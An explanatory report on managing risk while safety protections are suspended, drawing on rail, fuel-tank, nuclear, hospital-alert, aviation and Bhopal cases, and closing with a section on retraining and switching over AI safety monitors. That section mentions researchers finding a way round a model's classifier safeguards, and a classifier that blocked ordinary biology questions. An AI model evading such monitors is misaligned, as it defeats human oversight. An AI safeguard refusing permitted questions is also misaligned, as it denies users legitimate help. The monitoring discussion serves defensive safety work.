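| Date | Speed at collision (mph) | Outcome |
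|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2024 | 12 | Freight train hit a helper train; no derailment |
| 2 March 2024 | 13 | Three trains involved; 3 locomotives and 9 cars derailed |
| 6 December 2024 | 20 | 18 cars derailed across two trains |
| 23 December 2024 | 30 | 4 locomotives and 4 cars derailed |
| 19 December 2025 | 17 | Passenger equipment derailed; passengers and crew injured |
| 30 January 2026 | 27 | Moving train hit a standing train |
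| 18 May 2026 | 13 | 6 cars derailed |

The advisory emphasizes trains whose PTC is in Restricted Mode, in which it still works in part. On many systems, PTC in this mode enforces the upper limit of restricted speed, but it does not detect standing equipment or a switch in the wrong position, and it cannot determine how far the crew can see. Some crews treat the enforced limit as if it satisfied the whole rule. The evidence therefore concerns crews who rely on partial automation, and it does not show how crews behave when PTC is completely off.

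The advisory does not show that PTC's speed cap caused any particular collision, because it does not identify which of the seven trains were in Restricted Mode. The two trains that collided at 27 and 30 mph were probably not under a working 20 mph cap. The other five were traveling at or below 20 mph, so a cap at that speed would not have prevented their collisions.

The C3RS newsletter *Restricted Speed* (2025), from a confidential system for reporting close calls on railroads, warned of this misreading before the advisory was issued. It said that many people read the definition and simply travel at 20 mph. That number is easy to remember and check, whereas the distance a crew can see changes with curves and fog.

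Staying under the 20 mph cap is not enough, because the crew must also be able to stop within half the distance it can see. Suppose a train needs ten car lengths to stop from 20 mph. To travel at that speed, the crew needs to see 20 car lengths of clear track. If a curve cuts the view to ten car lengths, the train must be able to stop in five. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the crew must slow to about 14 mph. With a view of five car lengths, the limit is 10 mph. A long, heavy train or wet leaves on the rails would lower these speeds further.

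The Federal Railroad Administration recommends more realistic testing, in which railroads test crews as they follow other trains into occupied track and check video and recorder data to see whether the crews could have stopped in time. Many of the crews the agency is worried about would pass a test that only checks whether the train exceeded 20 mph.

### When slowing down makes people good enough

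Despite the seven collisions, people may be adequate substitutes if the operation is slow enough. The list contains only failures, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of trains that ran at restricted speed without hitting anything. The outcomes were also fairly mild, as only one entry mentions injuries and none mentions a death. A train at 13 mph has about 5% of the kinetic energy it would have at 59 mph, the limit for a passenger train that has lost PTC on a line with block signals.

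Lower speed also gives people more time. After the crash, Uber limited its test cars to 25 mph. The Tempe car was 243 feet from the point of impact when it came out of a curve and an attentive operator could have been expected to see the woman. At 25 mph, a car takes 6.6 seconds to cover that distance, so the operator could wait more than five seconds before braking and still stop before reaching her. At the car's actual speed, the NTSB allowed the operator 1.9 seconds to react.

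Uber also went back to two people in each car, and the operator in the driver's seat was responsible only for watching the road and taking over. It limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. Uber made all these changes together and also turned the factory protection back on, so no one can tell from later results how much the lower speed alone achieved.

Filling the tank more slowly gives the watcher more chances to notice a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the watcher reads the gauge every two minutes and has a one in three chance of overlooking the problem at each reading. At the full filling rate there is time for three readings, and the chance of missing the problem at all three is about one in 27. At half the rate there are 16 minutes, enough for eight readings, and the chance of missing it at all eight is about one in 6,600.

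These figures hold only if the watcher is there and each reading is a fresh look. With a 5% chance that the watcher is asleep or has left the room, the total chance of failure is 8.5% at the full rate and still 5% at half the rate. Slowing the delivery further would achieve almost nothing, because extra time does not help when the watcher is asleep or out of the room.

To guard against an absent watcher, the pump could stop automatically unless the watcher enters a new reading every two minutes. If this catches nine absences in ten, the chance of failure at half the filling rate drops from 5% to about 0.5%. At the full rate it would still be about 4%, because even an awake watcher would have too few chances to notice a problem. The watcher should have to type in the level, since people can learn to press a button without looking at the gauge.

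## Restoring the protection and proving that it works

The watcher at the tank can leave only when someone has shown that the trip can once again stop a delivery. Finishing the repair is not enough, because the technicians may have fitted a working switch but forgotten to remove the temporary wire that kept the pumps running during the repair.

### The order of the steps

For the example tank, the return to service would go like this:

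1. The technicians finish the work and clear away their tools and temporary wiring.
2. They remove every bypass and every forced signal. A forced signal is a value that someone has typed into the control logic in place of a real reading, such as a normal level, so that the work does not cause a shutdown.
3. They test the whole function by creating a high level at the sensor, or the closest safe imitation of one, and watching the inlet valve close.
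4. Someone who did not do the work checks that every switch, lever and valve is back in its working position.
5. The supervisor tells everyone who heard about the suspension that the trip is working.
6. The supervisor lifts the restrictions, so the filling rate returns to normal and the watcher leaves.
7. The supervisor closes the entry in the register and writes down the time.

Technicians can tick off bypasses against the permit, but the permit may not list them all. The test in step 3 can expose an unrecorded bypass. The check in step 4 has to come after the test, because testing often involves moving the same levers and valves that the trip depends on.

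The restrictions are lifted last because keeping the watcher for another half hour is only a small burden. If the test fails, the suspension continues, with the watcher in place and the time limit still running. The planned duration therefore needs to include time for the test and for fixing any faults it reveals.

### Testing the whole function

A tank's trip can pass a test of some of its parts and still not work. Sending an artificial signal to the trip's logic and checking that the right light comes on will not detect a seized valve, and closing the valve from the control room will not detect a loose wire between the logic and the valve.

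Besides its high-level switch, Buncefield had a red emergency stop button on the control-room screen that was supposed to close the valves on all the tanks. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button.

A complete test is not always possible. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons, including that setting off a canister of explosion suppressant destroys it and that some tests would expose workers to toxic material or high pressure. The usual alternative is to test the chain in overlapping sections, with each test starting at a point the previous one covered. This leaves no connection between sections untested, but someone has to draw the whole chain first to know where the sections meet.

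### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started automatically and ran as designed, but no water got through because a valve on each of the two supply lines was closed. An operator noticed and opened the valves about eight minutes later.

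Staff had closed the valves about 42 hours earlier to test the backup pumps. Probably nobody reopened them, though investigators could not rule out that someone had and that they later closed again. Lights on the control panel showed the valves' positions, but a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights. The plant also had no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes, and with eight-hour shifts, the control room would have changed hands about five times in that period.

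Running the pumps again would not have revealed the fault, because the pumps worked. A test that sent water all the way to the steam generators would have revealed it, and so would having a second person check the valves after the test, which is much easier to do on a running plant. The damage to the reactor came mostly from the loss of cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open, rather than from the closed valves.

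In a later notice to plants, the NRC called the valves perhaps "the most notorious example" of a staff error that had made an event worse. In its safety plan of November 1980, the NRC had told plants to review their procedures and, where necessary, to require independent verification. This does not seem to have ended the problem, because the notice warned plants about a number of such errors.

Independent verification works better when the checker goes alone with a list of the correct positions. A checker who walks round with the technician tends to see what the technician points out, and one who trusts the technician may sign without looking.

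### The switch at Buncefield

At Buncefield, even a careful checker might have approved a switch that did not work. The tank had a floating lid, which was supposed to lift a weight hanging from the high-level switch when the petrol got too high. Lifting the weight raised a magnet, which triggered the shutdown. A lever on top let technicians simulate this without filling the tank.

The lever had three positions. Technicians raised it to test the switch and returned it to horizontal for normal operation. The lowest position was for testing switches that detect a low level, which this tank did not need. On a high-level switch, that position disabled the protection. The contractor had left off the padlock, so nothing held the lever horizontal. After a test, the technicians either left the lever in the lowest position or left it free to fall there.

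The test showed that the switch responded while someone was holding the lever up, but could not show that it would still respond after that person had left. The test also bypassed the floating lid, so it did not cover the whole function.

The switch could have been disabled for at most 17 months, the time between its installation and the explosion. The missing padlock was discovered only after the explosion. According to IChemE, one of the earlier warning signs was that maintenance tests found the switch working while operating staff said it did not work.

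Step 4 would have caught the fault only if the checker had known where the lever belonged. Nobody at the site knew what the padlock was for, and apparently nobody at the contractor did either, so a second person would probably have made the same mistake. The list of correct positions should come from the manufacturer or from someone who has worked out how the device functions. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* later instructed sites with such switches to return the lever to the correct position after each test and lock it with the manufacturer's padlock.

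The manufacturer's own remedy, a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, was better because it protects the tank even if nobody understands why the pin is there.

### Alerts that stopped at a hospital

A protection can also stop working after a change that nobody expects to affect it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines computerised alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert was for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

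In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code in the hospital's records changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still applied only to code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and continued to trigger the alert. New patients had the new code and did not trigger it, but they would not have done so in their first year anyway. The fault therefore had no effect for a year, and then the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

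The fault lasted more than three years. One of the researchers discovered it by chance in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear for several test patients. The hospital corrected the fault the next day.

Step 3 would have caught this fault in 2009, but only if the tester had invented a patient who had started the drug more than a year earlier under the new code. A quick test on an existing patient would have passed.

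After this discovery, the team plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and found another failure. An alert suggesting lead tests for two-year-olds had not worked for 850 days, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working normally. Somebody had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking status by mistake and left them blank, so no child could meet them. The engineer may have meant to edit a different alert, in which case any testing would have focused on that one.

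Wright and colleagues therefore recommend regression testing, which means repeating the tests on everything a change was not supposed to affect. Acceptance tests for a retrained AI monitor need old cases as well as new ones for the same reason. Wright and colleagues also want someone other than the person who built an alert to test it.

Staff noticed false alarms much sooner than missing alerts, which gave them nothing to complain about. After a software upgrade at the same hospital, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests, and users complained immediately. Hospitals still depend heavily on such complaints. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by the same team, 27 had experienced malfunctions. Twenty-four of the officers had learned of some malfunctions from user reports, while only nine had found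 any through continuing tests. The sample was small and self-selected, so it cannot show how common malfunctions are.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including faults that appeared during upgrades or when staff moved alerts between computing environments. In interviews for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, staff who run clinical software in an Australian health district said they still found such errors hard to detect unless clinicians reported them.

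An automated safety system can malfunction without any local change to prompt a test. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert that suggested medication to help smokers quit, unless they were already taking a drug on its list. In 2021, American regulators approved one of the listed drugs as a nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray was added to the list automatically, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found the error after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

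Permanent test cases are a more dependable way to find faults than luck. For each alert, the hospital could keep an invented patient who should trigger it, run the tests every night and investigate any failure. This would have revealed within a day that the lead alert had stopped working. It would have missed the amiodarone fault unless someone had added a patient with the new code, so the test cases need updating too.

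### Looking back at the gap

Once the protection is back, someone should review what happened without it. The most urgent question is whether there were any demands. For the tank, this means searching the level records for every time the petrol passed the high-high mark. If it did so even once, the watcher or good luck prevented an overflow, and the assumed demand rate of once in ten years should be reconsidered. For an AI monitor, replaying the records can show whether there were any demands.

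The hospital had no direct record of how many alerts should have appeared, so Wright and colleagues estimated the number. They fitted a line to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for gradual growth and quieter weekends, and used it to predict the counts in between. The amiodarone alert should have appeared 33,293 times but appeared 23,519 times, so about 9,774 alerts, or 29% of the expected total, were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller because one patient could trigger the same alert repeatedly.

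An estimate like this measures only the size of the gap. To help the patients affected, a hospital can search for those who started the drug after the code changed and have had no recent thyroid test. Many of those tests would still be worth doing, whereas an overflow cannot be prevented a week later.

The review should also compare the actual duration with the plan. If an eight-hour job on the tank took 20 hours with nobody watching, the added risk was about 0.00023 instead of 0.00009, more than twice what the owner had agreed to accept. The overrun also helps with planning the next job, especially if the same task overruns every time.

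Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that people carried out the compensating measures. A watcher who records the tank level every five minutes should have 96 readings after eight hours. If the sheet has only 60, the tank went without a proper watch for more than a third of the job, which is a failure even if nothing went wrong during the shift.

Reviewing each job separately can miss a dangerous combination. At Buncefield, the gauge was unreliable and the high-level switch was disabled, so each fault made the site more dependent on the other device. The COMAH Competent Authority criticised managers for failing to examine the two together. Managers had little information to work with, because supervisors often didn't log a fault if a quick fix had cleared it, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking.

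### How often to test

Any test can also break something. Technicians at both Three Mile Island and Buncefield seem to have disabled a protection while testing it, and a test may itself require suspending a protection. A plant manager could reasonably ask whether it would be safer not to test a working trip.

Only tests reveal hidden faults, and HSE explains that these faults become more likely the longer a system goes untested. If they occur at a constant rate, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly half the fault rate multiplied by the interval between tests, because a fault that develops at a random moment stays hidden for half an interval on average. Switching the system off for testing raises this probability further, by the hours off divided by the hours between tests.

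Suppose the tank's trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, and each test takes it out of service for eight hours with nothing in its place.

| Time between tests | Failure on demand from hidden faults | From time off for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0002 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 1 month | 0.0008 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 4 months | 0.0033 | 0.0027 | 0.006 |
| 1 year | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.011 |
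| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

On these assumptions, weekly testing is about as bad as testing every five years, and the best interval is around four months. A shorter test would justify a shorter interval. If technicians test the trip between deliveries, when the tank cannot overfill, switching it off adds little risk. The objection therefore supports quick, well-timed tests more than rare ones.

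If one test in 100 leaves the trip disabled by mistake until the next test, this adds about 0.01 to the total whatever the interval, because more frequent tests produce more mistakes but each lasts for less time. The total is then 0.021 with yearly testing and 0.016 with testing every four months. A second person who checks the lever after each test and catches nine in ten of these mistakes would bring the yearly figure down to 0.012, so for this tank adding that check to a yearly test reduces the total more than tripling the number of tests.

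If the yearly test can reveal only 90% of hidden faults, the other 10% accumulate. Over ten years they add an average of 0.01 to the probability that the system fails when needed, about as much as the faults that the test does find. Plants can run partial tests while the process is operating and a complete test whenever it shuts down for other reasons. A complete test after five years would halve the extra 0.01.

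## Investigating whether the missing protection mattered

A protection that was off when an accident happened might not have helped, although people naturally blame the suspension. An investigator who assumes that it would have helped may overlook what did cause the accident. To avoid this, the investigator can apply a counterfactual test by asking what would have happened if the protection had been working and everything else had stayed the same.

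For a protection that warns people, the test has four questions:

1. Would it have detected this event?
2. How early?
3. Would someone have received the warning and acted on it?
4. Would there have been enough time left?

An automatic trip works without anyone receiving a warning, but the investigator still has to ask whether it would have been powerful enough to stop the accident. If the example tank leaked through a crack near its base, the missing trip would be irrelevant, because the level would never reach the high-high mark. Engineers can sometimes answer these questions by experiment, as Volvo did when it simulated the Tempe crash with automatic braking on, but otherwise the investigator has to estimate.

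A missing protection was a cause if the accident would probably not have happened with it in service. It was a contributing factor if it would probably not have prevented the accident but would have improved the chances of escape or reduced the harm. If neither is true, its absence made no difference. One accident can have several causes in this sense, because removing any one of them might have prevented it.

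### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) published the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, in 2004.

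Technicians had entered the Zurich control room at about 21:10 UTC to change how the centre divided up its airspace. They switched the radar to a reduced "fallback" mode, which did not automatically match aircraft to their flight plans or show a visual alert on the controller's screen when two aircraft were about to come too close. To compensate, the minimum distance between aircraft at the same height rose from five nautical miles to seven. At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres.

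By then, only one controller was working. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller then had to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, using a second workstation with its own screen and radio frequency. He tried seven times to telephone the airport there, but the backup telephone system was faulty.

The controller knew about the larger minimum distance but not that the visual alert was off, and nothing on his screen indicated it. Neither he nor his colleague had read the written instructions for the work. BFU considered this omission fairly unimportant, because the instructions did not explain how the work would affect the equipment. The controller also did not know that managers had assigned extra staff who could have helped him to the control room that night.

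The table gives the sequence of the last two and a half minutes.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 21:33:02 | 150 | The visual alert would have appeared |
| 21:33:24 | 128 | A similar alert appears at the Karlsruhe control centre in Germany |
| 21:33:36 | 116 | Karlsruhe starts trying to telephone Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last chance to keep the aircraft the required distance apart with a normal descent |
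| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | Collision-avoidance equipment tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide |

### Which warnings would have helped

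The missing visual alert was a cause by the definition above. The alert detects aircraft converging at the same height, and it would have left the controller 47 seconds to give a routine instruction. It would have appeared on both screens he was using, and BFU concluded that it would have drawn his attention and left him ample time. The main doubt is how quickly he would have looked at either screen while struggling with the telephone.

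The missing telephone lines were probably a contributing factor. Staff at Karlsruhe tried 11 times to get through. If the controller had answered the first call at once, he would have had only 13 seconds to maintain the required separation between the aircraft, but he would have known of the danger 73 seconds before he actually reacted. Working lines would also have let him reach Friedrichshafen at the first attempt, and he might then have noticed the conflict himself.

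The lines were technically available again at 21:34:37, and four calls came in before the collision. The controller answered none of them, very probably because nobody had told him that the lines were back. Answering the first would have gained him only about five seconds, so the failure to tell him probably made no difference.

The audible alert made no difference either. It worked, but it sounded 11 seconds after the controller had begun telling the Tupolev to descend. If he had heard it, he would have known that the situation was urgent, but not that the Boeing was also descending.

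The Zurich centre recorded the output of its main radar computer, which was still running in the background, and not the fallback picture that the controller was using. Within a week of the collision, Dawn carried an AFP report that the recording showed a conflict alarm being triggered. An investigator who trusted the recording might have wrongly concluded that the controller ignored a warning on his screen. To establish whether someone received a warning, investigators need a record of what that person's screen displayed.

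### The conflicting instructions

Both aircraft carried equipment that detects other aircraft and coordinates an escape by signalling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the signal to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction when their equipment signalled them to climb. The copilot questioned the descent, but the captain continued it, and the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds later. Both aircraft were descending when they collided.

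The controller's late instruction came seven seconds before the one from the onboard equipment, which was about the worst possible timing. BFU believed that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if the equipment had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the equipment if the controller had not spoken first. An early instruction would therefore have prevented the collision, and saying nothing probably would have too.

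This complicates using people as a compensating measure. A person who takes over from one protection can interfere with another that still works, so everyone needs to know beforehand which instruction takes priority. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against the equipment's advice, but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

### What the official causes leave out

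BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of their onboard equipment. The underlying causes it named were the unclear rules on that equipment, the failure to staff every open workstation at night, and managers' tolerance of leaving only one controller on duty. BFU did not name the missing visual alert as an immediate or underlying cause.

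BFU reasoned that air traffic control must work even where no such alert exists, and that the fallback mode was good enough for safe operations. This is compatible with its view that the alert would have given the controller ample time. The counterfactual test concerns only whether the accident would have happened with the alert working, whereas an official list of causes also reflects a judgement about what a well-run organisation should manage without. A count of accidents caused by missing protections would therefore leave out Überlingen if it were based on official lists.

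Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, commissioned Glasgow professor Chris Johnson to examine the accident report. His *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) traced each of BFU's 19 recommendations back to the causes it was meant to address. Two had no corresponding cause. One called for proper procedures for maintenance work, and the other for telephone systems that reroute calls automatically when the main system is off.

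Johnson thought a missing risk assessment explained why the controllers were so poorly prepared, and complained that BFU offered "few insights into the risk assessment procedures" needed before similar upgrades. BFU had recorded that no assessment took place and that the department responsible for managing risk did not know about the work. But it did not treat this as a cause, and its recommendation on maintenance does not mention risk assessment.

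The criticism is fair. A rule that two controllers must always be on duty would have helped in Zurich, but it does not cover what another centre should check before switching off its telephones. Still, the case that an assessment would have prevented the collision is weaker than the case that the visual alert would have. Somebody would have had to carry out the assessment, recognise the danger, persuade managers to change the plan and get the night shift to follow the new one. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all four would be 41%. Johnson acknowledged that nobody can run an experiment to find out.

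### Korean Air 801

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into Nimitz Hill on Guam while approaching the airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides pilots down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, using published minimum heights.

A ground-based system should have warned air traffic control that the aircraft was too low. The FAA, which ran it, had inhibited the warning because of concerns about its reliability, which for a warning system usually means false alarms. The system was still switched on, but its software ignored everything within 54 nautical miles and covered only a ring one mile wide beyond that, so it could not give a warning for any aircraft about to land.

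The warning would have come 64 seconds before impact, with the aircraft at 1,700 feet above sea level, according to NTSB's *KAL Flight 801*, an animation of the approach. The controller who received it would have had to tell the tower controller, who would then have radioed the crew. The board's findings, reproduced in FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), conclude that the warning would probably have alerted the first controller and that 64 seconds was long enough for the message to reach the crew.

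Even with enough time, the warning would have worked only if two controllers and a flight crew had all responded properly. If each had a 90% chance of doing so, the warning would have worked 73% of the time, and its absence would count as a cause. If each had a 75% chance, the figure would fall to 42%, and its absence would count as a contributing factor. The same findings give some reason for doubt, because they also state that the accident might have been avoided or less severe if the first controller had followed procedures strictly.

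The false alarms also mean there are two counterfactuals to consider. The FAA page's finding describes the first, in which the system was operating "as initially intended" and people trusted its warning. In the second, nobody had inhibited the warning, but it was still unreliable, and after months of false alarms the controllers might have been slower to react to a real one. The finding therefore supports repairing the system more strongly than it supports simply leaving it on.

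The NTSB named the crew's failures as the probable cause, including the captain's poor execution of the approach and his colleagues' failure to monitor it. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning, and its failure to manage the system adequately, as contributing to the accident. This classification is reasonable, but it seems inconsistent with the one for Überlingen. The official causes of that accident do not include the missing alert in Zurich, although it would have given over twice as much warning, directly to the person who could act on it.

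### Bhopal

At Bhopal, India, the question is whether the missing protections were powerful enough. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The reaction built up heat and pressure until a relief valve opened, and a cloud of gas drifted over nearby housing. More than 40 tons escaped, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The standard reference work *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* puts the deaths at close to 2,000 within a short period, while FABIG's *Union Carbide India Ltd (UCIL), Bhopal, India, 02 December 1984* gives a total of 3,787.

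Three protections were out of use: a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, and a flare to burn it. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page on a campaign website, quotes the company's 1985 report on all three. Staff had put the scrubber on standby on 23 October, after production of the chemical stopped, leaving 183,000 pounds in storage. The flare was out of service for maintenance. The tank was at 15 to 20 °C instead of the required temperature of about 0 °C. According to FABIG, someone had drained the refrigeration unit's coolant for use elsewhere in the plant.

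Storing the chemical was dangerous, as was making it, so the full tanks needed as much protection after production stopped as before. The shutdown may have made these suspensions look safe.

Engineers disagree about whether the scrubber and flare could have coped with such a large and rapid release. The answer depends on how fast the gas escaped as well as how much. Suppose, for illustration, that the scrubber could neutralise one ton an hour and that 40 tons escaped in two hours. The scrubber would have removed two tons, or 5%, which might have saved some lives but would not have prevented a disaster.

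The case that the missing protection mattered is stronger for refrigeration. In its report, as quoted by the campaigners, the company acknowledged that a colder tank would have slowed the reaction and considerably extended the time available. The company was facing lawsuits and had little reason to exaggerate this, which makes the admission more credible. A slower reaction would also have made the other protections more effective. If the same 40 tons had escaped over 20 hours, the imaginary scrubber would have removed half of them. Testing each protection separately can therefore understate the effect of having all three out of use.

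Extra time helps only if people use it well. According to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, an operator noticed at 23:00 that the tank's pressure was higher than usual, though still within its working range. Staff reported a leak near the scrubber at the same time. At 00:15, a release was reported in the process area, and pressure in the tank was rising rapidly. The staff therefore had 75 minutes from the first signs, and an investigator would need to know what they could have done with several more hours.

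The evidence is also poorer than for the two air accidents, which left flight recordings and radar data. The Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster* reports that Union Carbide's investigators told reporters they had been unable to interview the people involved promptly. The Indian government held its own inquiry. Sources also disagree about how long the scrubber had been off before the accident. FABIG says three weeks, but by the company's date it was nearly six. The difference affects estimates of how much risk the suspension added, but not the counterfactual test, because the scrubber was off that night in either case.

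On this evidence, the lack of refrigeration at least contributed to the disaster. The scrubber and flare might have reduced the harm, but there is no good reason to think that either alone would have prevented the disaster.

### What recurs

In all three accidents, more than one protection was missing. Zurich lost its visual alert, its telephones and its second controller within about ten minutes. On Guam, the missing glideslope made a descent error more likely, and the inhibited warning made it less likely that anyone would catch one. Bhopal had lost the protection that slowed a reaction and the two that dealt with the gas. Johnson recommended that planners assess the combined effect of such losses, because examining them one at a time can miss the worst case.

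Managers also left people to make up for the missing protection without preparing them. The Zurich controller did not know that the alert was unavailable, and residents of Wang Fuk Court did not know that their fire alarms were not working. At Southall, the driver had no help in place of his warning system. None of these people had agreed to take on an extra task, and they were already busy with their existing jobs.

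The arrangements had also come to seem normal, and each uneventful night would have made them look safer than they were. Night shifts in Zurich had relied on one controller for years, the inhibition on Guam had been in the software for at least 16 months, and the scrubber at Bhopal had been on standby for weeks.

### Hindsight and missing successes

These common features help with planning, but they do not show how dangerous a suspension is. Once people know how an accident happened, the path to it looks obvious. Before the Zurich upgrade, a planner would have had to pick out this danger from dozens of others, without knowing that an Airbus would be late or that the backup telephones would fail. But the planner could have known that one controller would be working alone while the alert and the main telephone lines were off. It is fair to criticise the centre for overlooking that combination,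 but not for failing to predict the whole sequence.

Johnson accused BFU of "20-20" hindsight for criticising the controllers' training. He thought BFU had assumed that training must have been at fault because people made errors. There is little evidence that better training would have been enough to cope with that night's workload. Johnson's own argument about risk assessment should be treated with the same caution.

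Selection is a more serious problem, because hardly anyone investigates a suspension that ends without an accident. Suppose there are 1,000 suspensions, a demand occurs in 50 of them, and the person replacing the protection fails in one demand out of ten. Investigators will find that the person failed in all five of the resulting accidents. A reader of the five reports could conclude that people are useless substitutes, although they succeeded 45 times. The risk of an accident is one in 200 per suspension, but nobody could work that out from the reports without knowing about the other 995 suspensions.

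The share of accidents that happen with a protection off is uninformative without knowing how often the protection is off. Suppose half of accidents happen with it off. If it is off for 1% of operating time, accidents are 99 times as frequent when it is off as when it is on. If it is off for half the time, they are equally frequent either way. The 99-fold difference could still exaggerate the protection's value, because maintenance itself can cause accidents.

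A better estimate would come from records of every suspension, including its length, the demands that occurred and what met them. Checking other sites after an accident also helps. After the Guam accident, the FAA rechecked the low-altitude warning system at all 193 of its sites that had one, and found that the system at Fayetteville, North Carolina, had not worked properly since the site got a new radar.

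Near misses are more common than accidents and can reveal a danger earlier. The Zurich centre had already had two near misses during daytime periods with a single controller, and the Swiss investigators and aviation regulator had both expressed concern. The centre replied that the practice was common in other countries. They were still arguing about it when the aircraft collided, and BFU found that nobody had objectively assessed the risk.

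## Updating or retraining an AI monitor without losing cover

The Zurich technicians changed the control centre's software while aircraft were relying on it. Developers change AI monitors far more often, but unlike someone repairing a valve, they can copy the monitor and keep the old version working while they train its replacement on other computers. Cover is at risk during the switch, and afterwards if the replacement is worse.

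### Why monitors need changing

A monitor is trained on examples, and over time the cases it reviews can stop resembling them. Engineers call this drift. For instance, programming agents might start using a new tool whose commands were not in the monitor's training data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives drift, the arrival of enough new data and a regular schedule as examples of triggers for retraining in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

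New kinds of misuse are more urgent. Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check requests and answers and pass suspicious requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding.

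False alarms can also be the reason for retraining. Fable 5 originally diverted almost all biology questions, and even "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests.

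A new version of the watched model can also make a monitor obsolete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic monitor that includes a probe, a calculation that takes little compute and uses the numbers a model produces internally as it writes. The probe guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's internal numbers. Another model's numbers mean something different, so that model needs its own probe. A monitor that reads only text can keep working, though the new model may misbehave in ways the monitor has not encountered.

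### From training to switch-over

For the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what to block, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. This took several weeks. The old classifier could stay in service meanwhile. Because its fault was blocking too much, the delay mainly inconvenienced users.

Retraining to close a hole is different, because the old monitor gives only partial cover until the new one is ready. Anthropic happened to avoid this problem because US export controls had led it to suspend Fable 5 for all users on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July with the new classifier in place. The order had the same effect as failing closed, but a developer cannot normally count on a government order to suspend access during retraining.

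Once the new version is ready, a careful switch-over could go like this:

1. Save the old version together with its settings and the software that prepares its inputs.
2. Test the new version on stored cases, including all those the old one caught.
3. Run both on live traffic, with only the old one able to block.
4. Set the new version's threshold.
5. Let the new version block for a small share of users, or let both versions block for everyone.
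6. Hand over all the traffic, but keep the old version running.
7. Retire the old version when the new one has worked for long enough, including at busy times.

### What a silent trial measures

Step 3 is a silent trial, which developers also call a shadow deployment. Anthropic ran one for its probe-based system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to a second classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation.

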